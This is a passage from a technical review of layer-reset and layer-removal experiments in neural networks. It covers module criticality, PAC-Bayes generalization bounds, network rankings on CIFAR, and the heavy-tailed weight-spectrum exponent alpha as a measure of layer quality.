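where $c$ is the rise in loss after a removal. A value of zero means that the damage simply adds up. Among the groups that weren't critical, neighbors had positive values, so removing both cost more than the sum of removing each. The effect faded with distance and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers. From four removed groups onwards, the best choice always split the removal into two or three separate runs. At that point, removing one continuous block gave a perplexity at least 18% higher than the best choice, and in one case almost seven times as high.

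The same pattern would explain why Zhang and colleagues had more success with every other layer than with neighboring ones. The pattern may not hold for every architecture, since *Six Layers Less* tentatively suggests that one large gap harms Whisper less than several small ones.

### Do other layers compensate?

If an intact layer makes up for a missing one, each of the two can look robust even though the network needs at least one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports direct evidence of such compensation. Disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to change its output, which partly made up for the loss. This happened even though parts of the network had never been randomly disabled during training.

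Layer normalization can partly compensate for a removed component without any specialized backup. If the removal shrinks the residual stream from a length of 10 to 9, layer normalization multiplies everything that remains by about 1.11, which strengthens any other component that supports the same prediction. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied this effect in attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Averaged across many layers, the rescaling offset around 30% of a disabled head's direct effect on the output. The measurements are noisy, and the calculation counted negative values as zero, which pushes the average up.

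But compensation by later layers doesn't seem to explain why removing neighboring layers together does so much damage. Su and colleagues measured how much of a removed update the later layers restored, and this correlated only weakly with the interaction between pairs of layers (0.17, compared with 0.72 for distance). They also ruled out that the layers' effects on the final scores simply add up, because the joint change differed from the sum by 50% to 70%. The example with a shrinking lead is therefore too simple for these models.

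The only explanation with some support was that nearby layers do similar work. If two layers add the same useful feature to the residual stream, the feature is lost only when both are removed. In two of the four models, groups with more similar outputs interacted more strongly, even when they were the same distance apart. The link was weak in the third model and absent in the fourth.

Allowing a network to adapt changes how many layers it can lose. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) removed up to half the layers of some language models with little loss on question-answering tests, but briefly fine-tuned the models afterwards. Even with a repair step, *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) could remove only one layer from a small language model under a strict limit on quality loss.

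Adaptation can also change which layers are best to remove. Su and colleagues replaced each run of missing layers with a single matrix, fitted to reproduce the run's output as closely as possible. Because one matrix can replace a whole run, the best choice became one continuous block, sometimes with a second run elsewhere. The intact Qwen3-1.7B has a perplexity of 26.5. The best removal of 12 of its 28 layers raised this to 229 without matrix replacements and 76 with them.

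## Measuring how far back a layer can move, and whether that predicts generalization

The parameter-counting bound of Zhang and colleagues, the first attempt to connect layer resets with generalization, depends on whether a network still works after a joint reset. The bound adds a penalty to the training error based on the numbers of weights $m$ and training examples $n$, but leaves out a fraction $\rho$ of the weights if they can all return to their starting values together with little harm.

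### Counting only the weights that matter

The 5 × 512 digit network of Mason-Williams and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could save. These are its parameters, including biases, the constants that each layer adds to its outputs:

| Layers | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| FC1 | 401,920 | 27.6% |
| FC2 | 262,656 | 18.0% |
| FC3, FC4 and FC5 | 787,968 | 54.1% |
| FC6 | 5,130 | 0.4% |
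| Whole network | 1,457,674 | 100% |

Re-initializing FC3, FC4 or FC5 alone lowers test accuracy by less than 2 points. If all three could return to their starting weights together, $\rho$ would be 0.54, and only 669,706 parameters would count.

But layers that are robust when reset alone often aren't when reset together. If this network behaves like the 5 × 256 one, which tolerated a reset of every second layer, FC3 and FC5 could be reset together, but not along with FC4, and $\rho$ would be 0.36.

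Even leaving the full 54% of parameters out of the count wouldn't make the bound useful. Suppose the penalty is $\sqrt{m/n}$, a simplified version of the bounds that count parameters. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, it falls from 4.9 to 3.3, so the bound allows an error rate of 330% instead of 490%. The penalty would fall to 10 percentage points only if no more than 600 parameters counted. Still, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most newer alternatives are even looser.

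The count also includes either all of a layer's parameters or none of them. Resetting FC1 lowers accuracy by 40 points, so all 401,920 of its parameters count, even if the network would work well with FC1 moved halfway back to its starting weights.

### Module criticality

Chatterji and colleagues replace this count with a measure of how far back each module, or single linear step, can move. They draw a straight line between the module's starting weights $\theta_i^0$ and its final trained weights $\theta_i^F$, and leave the rest of the network trained. A point on the line is

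$$\theta_i^\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0 + \alpha\,\theta_i^F$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the module has its trained weights, and at $\alpha = 0$ it has its initial weights. At $\alpha = 0.25$ each weight keeps a quarter of the change that training made to it.

They also add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight in the module. This tests whether the network needs the exact weights at that point on the line or would work with any weights nearby. The module's criticality is

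$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha,\,\sigma}\; \frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_i^F - \theta_i^0\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where the minimum covers all values of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 that keep the average training error at or below a limit $\varepsilon$. The numerator is the squared distance that still separates the module from its starting weights. Chatterji and colleagues picture the line as the floor of a valley in the loss, with $\sigma$ as the valley's width. Criticality is low if the module can move most of the way back through a wide valley.

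As an invented example, suppose training moved each of two modules by a distance of 10. The table gives the largest $\sigma$ that keeps the training error within the limit at each of five points on the line, and the resulting ratio.

| $\alpha$ | Robust module: largest $\sigma$ | Robust module: ratio | Critical module: largest $\sigma$ | Critical module: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 40,000 |
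| 0.8 | 0.09 | 7,900 | 0.045 | 31,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 3,900 | 0.01 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 400 | Over the limit | – |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0 | Over the limit | – |

The critical module's lowest ratio among these points is 31,600, at $\alpha = 0.8$. Moving the module back to $\alpha = 0.5$ shortens the remaining distance, but the valley narrows so much that the ratio rises.

The robust module has a criticality of zero. The formula gives the same value for any module that can be returned to its starting weights and still tolerate a little noise, however far training moved it. If the robust module could be moved back only to $\alpha = 0.1$, its criticality would be 400.

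Network criticality is the sum of the criticalities of a network's modules. Chatterji and colleagues argue that generalization depends on this total rather than on the number of critical modules, and that a lower total is better. Their reasoning resembles the argument about effective parameters. A network that can stay close to its starting weights has used less of its freedom to fit the training data, so it should do about as well on new data as on that data.

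Low criticality predicts a small generalization gap, not necessarily high accuracy. Chatterji and colleagues give the extreme case of a network whose weights never change, which has almost no gap because it does equally badly on training data and new data. The measure is therefore meant for comparing networks that all have low training error.

### From criticality to a bound

The formula for criticality comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a distribution of networks rather than a single network. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) explains that these bounds usually add a complexity term to the training error, as parameter-counting bounds do, but that this term measures how far learning has moved the distribution.

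Before seeing any data, the theorist chooses a probability distribution $P$ over possible weights, called the prior. After training, the theorist chooses a second distribution $Q$, the posterior, which may depend on the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, measures how much $Q$ differs from $P$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L_{\mathcal{D}}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q[L_S] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

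where $\mathbb{E}_Q$ is the average over networks drawn from $Q$, $L_S$ is the training error and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the true risk.

Chatterji and colleagues center the prior on the starting weights, which is allowed because those weights don't depend on the data. They center the posterior on the partly rewound weights $\theta_i^{\alpha}$ and give it the spread $\sigma_i$. If both distributions are Gaussian and have the same spread, module $i$ contributes

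$$\frac{\alpha_i^2\,\|\theta_i^F - \theta_i^0\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

to the divergence, which is half of the ratio in the definition of criticality. So a module is cheap if it stays near its starting weights or if its weights need little precision.

The proof needs one more step, because the prior's spread has to be fixed in advance, while the best $\sigma_i$ becomes known only after training. Chatterji and colleagues prepare a long list of possible spreads beforehand and pay a small penalty for choosing from it, much as Zhang and colleagues propose to do with several guesses about which layers are robust. Their simplified result for the trained network is

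$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{1}{4}\mu' + \log(n/\delta) + \text{smaller terms}}{n-1}}$$

where $\mu'$ is a version of network criticality.

This last formula depends on a conjecture, because the theorem covers the rewound and noisy network, not the trained one. Chatterji and colleagues assume that moving weights back towards their starting values and adding noise never lowers the test error. If so, any upper bound on the altered network's error also applies to the trained network. They expect the assumption to hold for almost any realistic data, although rewinding a layer can improve test accuracy when some of the training labels are wrong.

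The experiments differ from the bound in a second way. The bound's $\mu'$ requires values of $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ that keep the error low when all the modules move back at once. Chatterji and colleagues moved one module at a time and added up the results, because this makes the search much easier. Because networks tolerate joint resets badly, $\mu'$ could be much larger than this sum. A module with a criticality of zero on its own may have to stay near its trained weights when the others move too.

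Even with the smaller sum, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything useful. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the lowest network criticality is 170,000, with an error limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Leaving out the logarithm and the smaller terms, the formula gives

$$0.1 + \sqrt{\frac{170{,}000/4}{49{,}999}} \approx 1.02$$

or an error rate of at most 102%. The limit of 10% is itself a problem, since the bound could never fall below it, and every convolutional network in the comparison has a generalization gap smaller than that. What remains is the possibility that criticality ranks networks correctly, even though it can't put a useful number on their errors.

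### Ranking nine networks

Chatterji and colleagues first compared a ResNet-18 trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels with one trained after 20% of the labels were randomized. The first had an error of 4.62% and the second 35%. Network criticality was higher for the second, as it should be if higher criticality predicts worse generalization. But they also trained the second network without weight decay and without randomly flipping and cropping the images, and both changes could affect how far the weights move.

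The main test used nine networks on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The nine included ResNets, VGGs, DenseNet-121, whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly, and two very wide fully connected networks, FCN I and FCN II. Chatterji and colleagues trained each network until its training loss fell below a fixed value, so that differences in training fit would have little influence. The table lists the networks in order of their generalization gap on CIFAR-10.

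| Network | CIFAR-10 gap (%) | CIFAR-10 criticality (thousands) | CIFAR-100 gap (%) | CIFAR-100 criticality (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.61 | 220 | 30.6 | 1,600 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.3 | 170 | 29.3 | 1,400 |
| ResNet-101 | 6.4 | 630 | 25.5 | 1,300 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.6 | 180 | 31.1 | 1,900 |
| VGG-16 | 7.47 | 270 | 32.69 | 4,600 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.8 | 410 | 35.3 | 2,600 |
| VGG-11 | 8.51 | 280 | 43.5 | 240 |
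| FCN II | 26.45 | 6,200 | 53.17 | 23,000 |
| FCN I | 29.83 | 5,700 | 57.59 | 12,000 |

To score the ranking, they used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the networks in pairs. A pair agrees if the network with the higher criticality also has the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Network criticality scored 0.55 on both datasets. The next best measure scored 0.42 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on CIFAR-100. Others, such as the product of the weight matrices' norms, had negative scores.

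In the CIFAR-10 columns, criticality and the generalization gap rank 28 of the 36 pairs of networks in the same order and 8 in the opposite order, so $\tau = 20/36$, which matches the published score. But 14 of the 28 agreements are between a fully connected network and a convolutional one. These pairs are easy to rank correctly because the fully connected networks have gaps at least three times as large and criticalities at least nine times as large as any of the others.

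Without the fully connected networks, 14 pairs agree and 7 disagree, and $\tau$ falls to 0.33. A random ordering of seven networks would score at least that high about 19% of the time, compared with about 2% for the original result with nine. The evidence that criticality can tell good convolutional networks apart, which is the hard part of the task, is therefore much weaker than the headline figure suggests. Four of the seven disagreements involve ResNet-101, which has the highest criticality of the seven convolutional networks but the third-smallest gap.

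Without the fully connected networks, the CIFAR-100 results also give $\tau = 0.33$, but almost all the misordered pairs include VGG-11. It has by far the lowest criticality, but the largest generalization gap of the convolutional networks. Among the other six, criticality orders 14 of 15 pairs correctly. Either criticality predicts the gap well but fails badly on one architecture, or something went wrong in measuring VGG-11. Repeating the measurement with several random starts could settle this.

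Criticality looks better when compared with the measure that came second on CIFAR-10, which Chatterji and colleagues call "PAC Bayes". This measure is the same sum with $\alpha$ fixed at 1, so it adds noise to the trained weights without moving them back. Comparing the two isolates the contribution of rewinding, which raises the number of pairs that agree from 25 to 28 on CIFAR-10 and from 22 to 28 on CIFAR-100. With the fully connected networks excluded, PAC Bayes scores only about 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and −0.24 on CIFAR-100, so rewinding does seem to add information about these networks.

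### Where the ranking fails

In an appendix, Chatterji and colleagues report a harder test, comparing four versions of ResNet-18 that differ only in their number of channels. On CIFAR-10, network criticality ranked them in exactly the wrong order.

| Width | CIFAR-10 gap (%) | CIFAR-10 criticality (thousands) | CIFAR-100 gap (%) | CIFAR-100 criticality (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 6.27 | 100 | 30.4 | 1,500 |
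| 2× | 5.13 | 130 | 31.8 | 1,300 |
| 4× | 4.61 | 220 | 30.6 | 1,600 |
| 8× | 2.88 | 670 | 28.4 | 2,800 |

Here $\tau$ is −1 on CIFAR-10 and −0.66 on CIFAR-100. Every other measure that Chatterji and colleagues tried also had negative scores. They say that all the measures do poorly on this task, and leave a better version of criticality to future research.

The failure also affects the main result. The 4× version is the ResNet-18 from the comparison of nine networks, and nothing in the theory excludes the other widths. Adding just the 8× version would lower $\tau$ on CIFAR-10 from 0.56 to 0.33, because it has the smallest gap and a higher criticality than any other convolutional network.

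A wider network has more weights, so the squared distance from the starting weights tends to grow even if each weight moves less. On CIFAR-10, this distance rises almost fourfold from the narrowest version to the widest, yet the wider networks generalize better. Any measure that adds up distances over all the weights without adjusting for their number therefore risks penalizing width. Zhang and colleagues found that single layers of fully connected networks become more robust with width, so the average damage from single resets can fall while the total in the bound rises.

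Gavrikov and colleagues avoided differences in architecture by comparing their fifty ResNet-50s. They averaged each network's criticality over its layers and compared the average with the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Spearman's rank correlation was −0.46, so networks with higher criticality tended to be less accurate, as Chatterji and colleagues predicted. But without the adversarially trained networks, the correlation weakened to −0.17, and Gavrikov and colleagues consider a causal connection unlikely.

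Adversarial training can produce a negative correlation between criticality and accuracy even without a direct link between them. It raises criticality and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so including a group of adversarially trained networks makes the overall trend more negative.

The results from the fifty networks don't directly test the original measure, because Gavrikov and colleagues used fresh random weights instead of moving layers back towards their starting weights. The studies also differ in whether they predict accuracy or the generalization gap.

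Gavrikov and colleagues also misstate the earlier finding by Chatterji and colleagues, who claim that less complex networks generalize better and label their measure "lower is better". Gavrikov and colleagues report in their introduction that average module criticality correlates with performance, and conclude that "more complex networks seem to generalize better".

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that higher criticality may go with better networks. They base this on their reversed reading of Chatterji and colleagues' result and on earlier research which found that PixMix, whose networks have the highest average criticality of the fifty, improves several kinds of safety as well as accuracy. Read correctly, Chatterji and colleagues' result doesn't support the suggestion, and PixMix looks more like a counterexample to that result. The correlation of −0.46 is also weak evidence against the suggestion.

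### Does the measure survive small changes in training?

A useful measure of generalization should stay about the same when a change in training hardly affects the network's performance. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures fail this requirement. One of their examples is the path norm, which measures the size of a network's weights. In a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing, lowering the learning rate of the Adam training algorithm from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, while the test error barely changed.

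Standard PAC-Bayes measures, which are closely related to network criticality, were less sensitive to such changes. But one of them gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks made very different numbers of errors on the three datasets.

Network criticality does better on this second point. It is higher on CIFAR-100 than on the easier CIFAR-10 for eight of the nine networks, with VGG-11 again the exception. But this doesn't set it apart from the version without rewinding, which is higher on CIFAR-100 for all nine.

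There is less evidence on the first point. Chatterji and colleagues repeated their reset experiment with Adam and with another way of drawing the starting weights, and saw a similar pattern of critical modules. This shows that the pattern is fairly stable, but doesn't establish whether the total is. They also stopped training at a fixed loss, so they couldn't observe any later drift. Zhang and Louis recommend checking whether a measure keeps changing after a network already classifies every training example correctly, and a measure based on distance from the starting weights could well keep changing.

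The shape of the valley also depends on how the network was trained. Chatterji and colleagues found that the error of their ResNet-18 rose steadily as they moved a module back. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, moved whole blocks of a ResNet-18 along the same kind of line and sometimes found a barrier, a stretch where the loss is higher than at the initial weights, so moving a block partway back can raise the loss more than resetting it completely. Batch normalization may explain the difference. Chatterji and colleagues trained their ResNets without it, and when Vlaar and Frankle removed it, the barriers along the path for the whole network disappeared.

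Vlaar and Frankle then changed the training in many ways and found that the path's shape did not reliably follow test accuracy. Training on less data lowered the barriers for individual blocks but also lowered accuracy, and making the network deeper raised both. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet removed the barrier along the path for the whole network and improved accuracy. These results are evidence against the simpler idea that an easy path back to the starting weights is a sign of good generalization, but they don't test the formula, because Vlaar and Frankle measured barriers rather than criticality.

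### Criticality in transfer learning and translation

Other researchers have used criticality to compare parts of a single network, which doesn't require criticality to rank different networks correctly. In transfer learning, a network trained on one task is trained further on another, usually with less data. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on chest X-rays and on drawings. Because this second round of training starts from useful weights rather than random ones, moving a layer back toward its starting weights shows how much it needed to change for the new task.

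They altered the measure by making the noise proportional to the size of the module's weights, starting from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one, and following the route that training took as well as the straight line. On both routes, the valleys became narrower from the input towards the output. This fits the common view that early layers detect general features, such as edges, while later layers specialize. The final classifier also became critical in the transferred networks, as expected when the set of labels changes.

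Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, used a related measure to decide which part of a network to retrain. For each module, they searched for the weight change that most reduced the network's resistance to adversarial attacks, allowing changes of up to 10% of the norm of the module's weights. They then retrained only the least critical module, where this change did the least harm, on ordinary images and moved its weights partway to the new values. Accuracy on ordinary and distorted images rose by around 1.5 percentage points, with no loss of resistance to attacks. The measure doesn't use the starting weights, so its success doesn't show that rewinding would pick the same module.

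In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) simplified criticality for machine translation by leaving out the noise and taking the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the loss in translation quality below 0.5 BLEU points. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches human ones, from 0 to 100. Their Transformers had an encoder, which reads the original sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. In general, the decoder's MLP parts were the most critical, and the attention parts that look back at the words already written were the least critical. Parts close to the input or output mattered more than those in the middle.

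Deleting each part instead gave mostly the same ranking, except for the lowest MLP parts of the decoder. These looked important when deleted but were not very critical, because translation quality was poor at $\alpha = 0$ but recovered long before $\alpha = 1$. They needed some of their training, but far from all of it, and neither deleting nor fully resetting them could have shown this.

Wang and Tu also reset the least important parts to their starting weights and trained the whole network for another 20,000 steps. They chose these parts by deletion rather than by criticality. The score rose from 27.56 to 27.70 for English to German and from 40.75 to 41.03 for English to French, while the same amount of extra training without the reset slightly lowered both scores. Both gains are smaller than the 0.5 points that Wang and Tu treat as a significant difference.

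## Trying to find critical layers from the weights alone

The reset test needs data and a separate evaluation for every layer. A statistic calculated from the weights alone would take less compute, and would also work for a downloaded model whose data are private. Researchers have tried several such statistics, but none reliably separates critical layers from robust ones.

### Distance and stretching

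The most obvious measure to try is how far training moved a layer's weights, since resetting a layer that stayed close to its starting weights should do little harm. Zhang and colleagues measured this distance as the root-mean-square change per weight and as the largest change in any single weight. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, neither was clearly related to robustness.

In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square change in a layer's weights seemed to track its robustness, because the more robust upper layers had changed less. The largest change in any single weight did not track robustness, since it was large in upper layers that tolerated a reset. In a ResNet-50 trained without weight decay or batch normalization, critical layers had changed slightly more than robust ones. The link was less clear when training used both. Zhang and colleagues compared heatmaps and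 gave no correlation coefficients, so these are rough impressions.

A small change can have a large effect if it is concentrated in one direction, but an ordinary distance doesn't measure that concentration. Chatterji and colleagues therefore tried the operator norm of the change, which is the most that the change can stretch any input of length 1. This norm didn't distinguish critical from robust modules in their ResNet-18 either, possibly because the network's real inputs rarely point in the direction that the change stretches most.

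They also compared the spectrum of a critical module with that of a robust one, and the two looked similar. The spectrum is the list of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along each of its main directions. However, this ResNet-18 had only one clearly critical module, so neither comparison is strong evidence about critical modules in general.

### The power-law exponent

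The best-known weights-only statistic is an exponent called $\alpha$, which has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in module criticality. To compute it for a weight matrix $W$, one takes the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$, which are the squares of the singular values of $W$. One then fits a power law to the largest of them:

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_{\min}$$

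Here $\rho$ is the density of eigenvalues and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the point where the fit begins. If $n$ eigenvalues lie above that point, the standard estimate is

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}$$

For example, the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 give an $\alpha$ of about 2, while 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 give about 5. A low $\alpha$ means a "heavy tail", with some eigenvalues far larger than the rest. The eigenvalues of an untrained random matrix fall within a limited range, so its $\alpha$ is usually high. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 untrained 512 × 512 layers and found a median $\alpha$ of 9.

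Martin and Mahoney proposed that the heavy tail comes from correlations that training builds into the weights. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they reported that more than 80% of the layers they examined in pretrained image and language models had an $\alpha$ between 2 and 4, and that nearly all the others were below 6. An $\alpha$ between 2 and 6 came to be seen as the sign of a well-trained layer. As Mason-Williams and colleagues summarize this view, a layer with a higher value is underfitted and one with a lower value is overfitted.

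The main evidence is about whole models. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) combined the layers' $\alpha$ values into a "weighted alpha", weighting each by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) tested this and other statistics on hundreds of published models in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. In a series of 19 ResNets, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between weighted alpha and reported test performance had a magnitude of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for two measures based on norms. The plain average of $\alpha$ was worse at ranking well-trained models, but Martin, Peng and Mahoney recommend it for distinguishing them from poorly trained ones.

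### Rescaling the weights

Mason-Williams and colleagues first show that most of these statistics can change without any change in what the network computes. Take a network with two layers, $W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x)$. Multiply $W_1$ by a positive number $b$ and divide $W_2$ by $b$. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by $b$ multiplies its output by $b$, so the two changes cancel:

$$\frac{1}{b}W_2\,\text{ReLU}(bW_1x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1x)$$

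With $b = 10$, the eigenvalues for the first layer become 100 times larger and those for the second 100 times smaller, but every output stays the same. A layer's norm can therefore take any positive value without affecting the network's accuracy. The same is true of its weighted alpha, which depends on the largest eigenvalue. The plain $\alpha$ does not change, because its estimate uses only ratios of eigenvalues.

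Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging over the layers leads to the same conclusion. This isn't true of the averages of log norms that Martin and colleagues used, because the factors of $b$ cancel there too:

$$\ln\!\left(b^2\|W_1\|^2\right) + \ln\!\left(\|W_2\|^2/b^2\right) = \ln\|W_1\|^2 + \ln\|W_2\|^2$$

It is true of the averaged weighted alpha, unless both layers have the same $\alpha$. So the argument rules out norms as a measure of individual layers, but not every norm-based measure of a whole network.

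### Testing α with resets

A reset can change $\alpha$, although rescaling can't. Mason-Williams and colleagues reasoned that if resetting a robust layer barely changes the network's behavior, it should barely change a good measure of quality too.

In the hundred trained 5 × 512 networks, each layer's average $\alpha$ was between 3.8 and 4.8. After a reset, the values varied widely and were mostly far above 6, whether or not the network kept its accuracy. Larger models behaved similarly. In GPT-2 Large, giving an attention input matrix fresh random weights raised its $\alpha$ to 23 on average but barely affected accuracy. In ResNet-34, by contrast, 43% of the reset skip-connection convolutions had an $\alpha$ between 2 and 6, although accuracy averaged only 16%.

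The table shows the rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) between a layer's $\alpha$ after the reset and the network's accuracy. If $\alpha$ worked as claimed, the correlation should be clearly negative. The last two columns show how often the network stayed within 10% of its original accuracy.

| Network | Mean α, trained | Correlation with accuracy | Accuracy kept, α from 2 to 6 | Accuracy kept, other α |
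|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 512 | 4.2 | −0.05 | 44% | 39% |
| ResNet-34 | 3.4 | 0.01 | 0% | 2% |
| ViT | 4.3 | −0.04 | 100% | 84% |
| GPT-2 | 3.9 | −0.04 | 71% | 90% |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.0 | −0.13 | 88% | 97% |
| Pythia-1B | 4.8 | – | No cases | 80% |

The paper calls the last two columns true and false positive rates, which makes sense only if it treats $\alpha$ as the outcome and accuracy as the prediction. Its counts of layers inside the range confirm this reading. The four downloaded models with any such cases had only 7 to 25 each, so the ViT's 100% means 12 resets out of 12. Overall, an $\alpha$ in the supposedly good range is a poor indicator of whether the network still works.

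For the 5 × 512 networks, part of this result was inevitable. A layer's starting weights and a fresh draw come from the same distribution, so any statistic computed from that one matrix has the same average value for both. But resetting a layer to its starting weights usually preserves accuracy, while using a fresh draw destroys it. A measure of single layers would therefore fail this test unless it also took the neighboring layers into account.

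Critical layers could be found without resetting them if the *trained* layer's $\alpha$ predicted the damage. The averages for the 5 × 512 networks show little sign of this. FC1, by far the most critical layer, has the highest $\alpha$, at 4.8. FC6, the next most sensitive, has the lowest, at 3.8, though this value is uncertain because it was fitted to only ten eigenvalues. The four layers between them all have values of 4.1 or 4.2, but re-initializing FC2 does over three times as much damage as re-initializing any of the other three. Comparing $\alpha$ with damage across the 145 matrices tested in GPT-2 Large would be more informative.

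Mason-Williams and colleagues also question whether the eigenvalues follow a power law. In the 5 × 512 networks, a log-normal distribution fitted significantly better in every layer. In the five larger models, most comparisons were inconclusive, but the power law never fitted significantly better than the log-normal. A power law with an exponential cutoff also often fitted better than a plain power law, but the theory allows for such a cutoff, so this is less of a problem for it.

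### Does this refute α as a measure of whole models?

Altering one layer can't refute a claim about averages over whole models. If resetting one matrix in GPT-2 Large raises that matrix's $\alpha$ from 4 to 23, the average over 145 matrices rises only from 4.01 to about 4.14. Martin and colleagues also wrote that they did not aim to evaluate a single model. They compared models that other people had trained in ordinary ways, which doesn't include a trained network with one random layer. One could also argue that a high $\alpha$ is correct for the reset layer, since that layer is untrained.

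The reset results are a more serious problem for methods that use $\alpha$ to treat layers differently, such as by setting how much to prune each layer or its learning rate, because a trained layer can have a good $\alpha$ even if the network would work without that layer's training.

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the average $\alpha$ separately by training 5 × 512 networks from starting weights with different spectra. Networks that started with an average $\alpha$ between 1 and 3 failed to learn, and their $\alpha$ stayed in that range. Those that started above 6 learned well, and their $\alpha$ fell towards the range from 2 to 6, though some ended above it. The final $\alpha$ depended strongly on the starting $\alpha$. They conclude that trained models tend to fall between 2 and 6 partly because of the usual ways of drawing starting weights.

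They then fixed $\alpha$ throughout training at values between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20. The three groups reached about the same accuracy, roughly 90%, so a good $\alpha$ is clearly not necessary for that level of performance. Fixing the spectrum did lower accuracy in every group compared with normal training, which reached 96.8%.

Another experiment separated each weight matrix's singular values from the directions in which it stretches its inputs. All singular values started at 1, and the networks had no biases.

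| What could change in training | Test accuracy (%) | Final average α |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and singular values | 97.5 | 34.5 |
| Directions only | 95.5 | About 100,000 |
| Singular values only | 37.2 | 10.2 |

A network can perform well without an average $\alpha$ between 2 and 6, the supposedly good range. The best network's $\alpha$ was far outside this range, while the worst network's came closest to it. The spectrum still mattered, because keeping it fixed raised the error from 2.5% to 4.5%. $\alpha$ also tracked training progress in the best network, falling from 249 after one epoch to 34.5 as accuracy improved.

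None of these experiments tests the original finding that such statistics can rank ordinarily trained models from the same series. That correlation could be real even if $\alpha$ doesn't cause good performance. To refute the finding, researchers would need to show that the ranking fails on new series of ordinarily trained models.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, offer a newer defense. They concede that the earlier metrics lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and derive a new one from Bayesian statistics. It uses only the weights of the final layer. With the best choice of scale, it depends on

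$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}}$$

which is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal and grows as they become more unequal. Rescaling the layer doesn't affect this ratio. Wilson and colleagues report that their measure strongly predicts test accuracy among published image models, Pythia models and Qwen3.5 models.

Their derivation assumes that the final layer's weights are the smallest that turn the outputs of the layer below into the correct training answers. Resetting an earlier layer breaks this assumption, so a failure on reset networks wouldn't count against the theory. For the same reason, the measure can't find critical layers. Giving FC1 fresh random weights drops accuracy to chance but doesn't change the final layer's weights, and therefore doesn't change the measure.

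### Measures that use data

Running images through the network gives better results. In the 5 × 512 networks, differences between trained and reset layers in which units were active separated re-initialized layers from re-randomized ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues also separated the two kinds by applying the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, to the layers' outputs.

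They explain this with the lottery ticket hypothesis. In a ReLU network, the signs of the weights help determine which units are active for a given input, and so which subnetwork processes it. If training leaves these subnetworks mostly intact, the starting weights will still activate them, whereas drawing new random weights reverses about half the signs. Their evidence is the hybrid reset with copied signs, which also preserves much of the old random projection.

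A third measure, linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), was less successful. It tests whether images represented similarly in one layer are also represented similarly in another, regardless of which unit carries which information. It may do worse because shuffling a layer's units would ruin the network's accuracy but leave CKA unchanged. Chatterji and colleagues also used CKA to compare their trained ResNet-18 with rewound versions. Rewinding a robust module left the networks similar, while rewinding a critical one gradually made them less similar.

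These measures help explain why resetting a layer does damage, but they save little work. To compute them, the experimenter must reset the layer and run the test images through it. Running the images through the remaining layers as well would give the accuracy itself.

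## Resetting layers to find where memorized examples are stored

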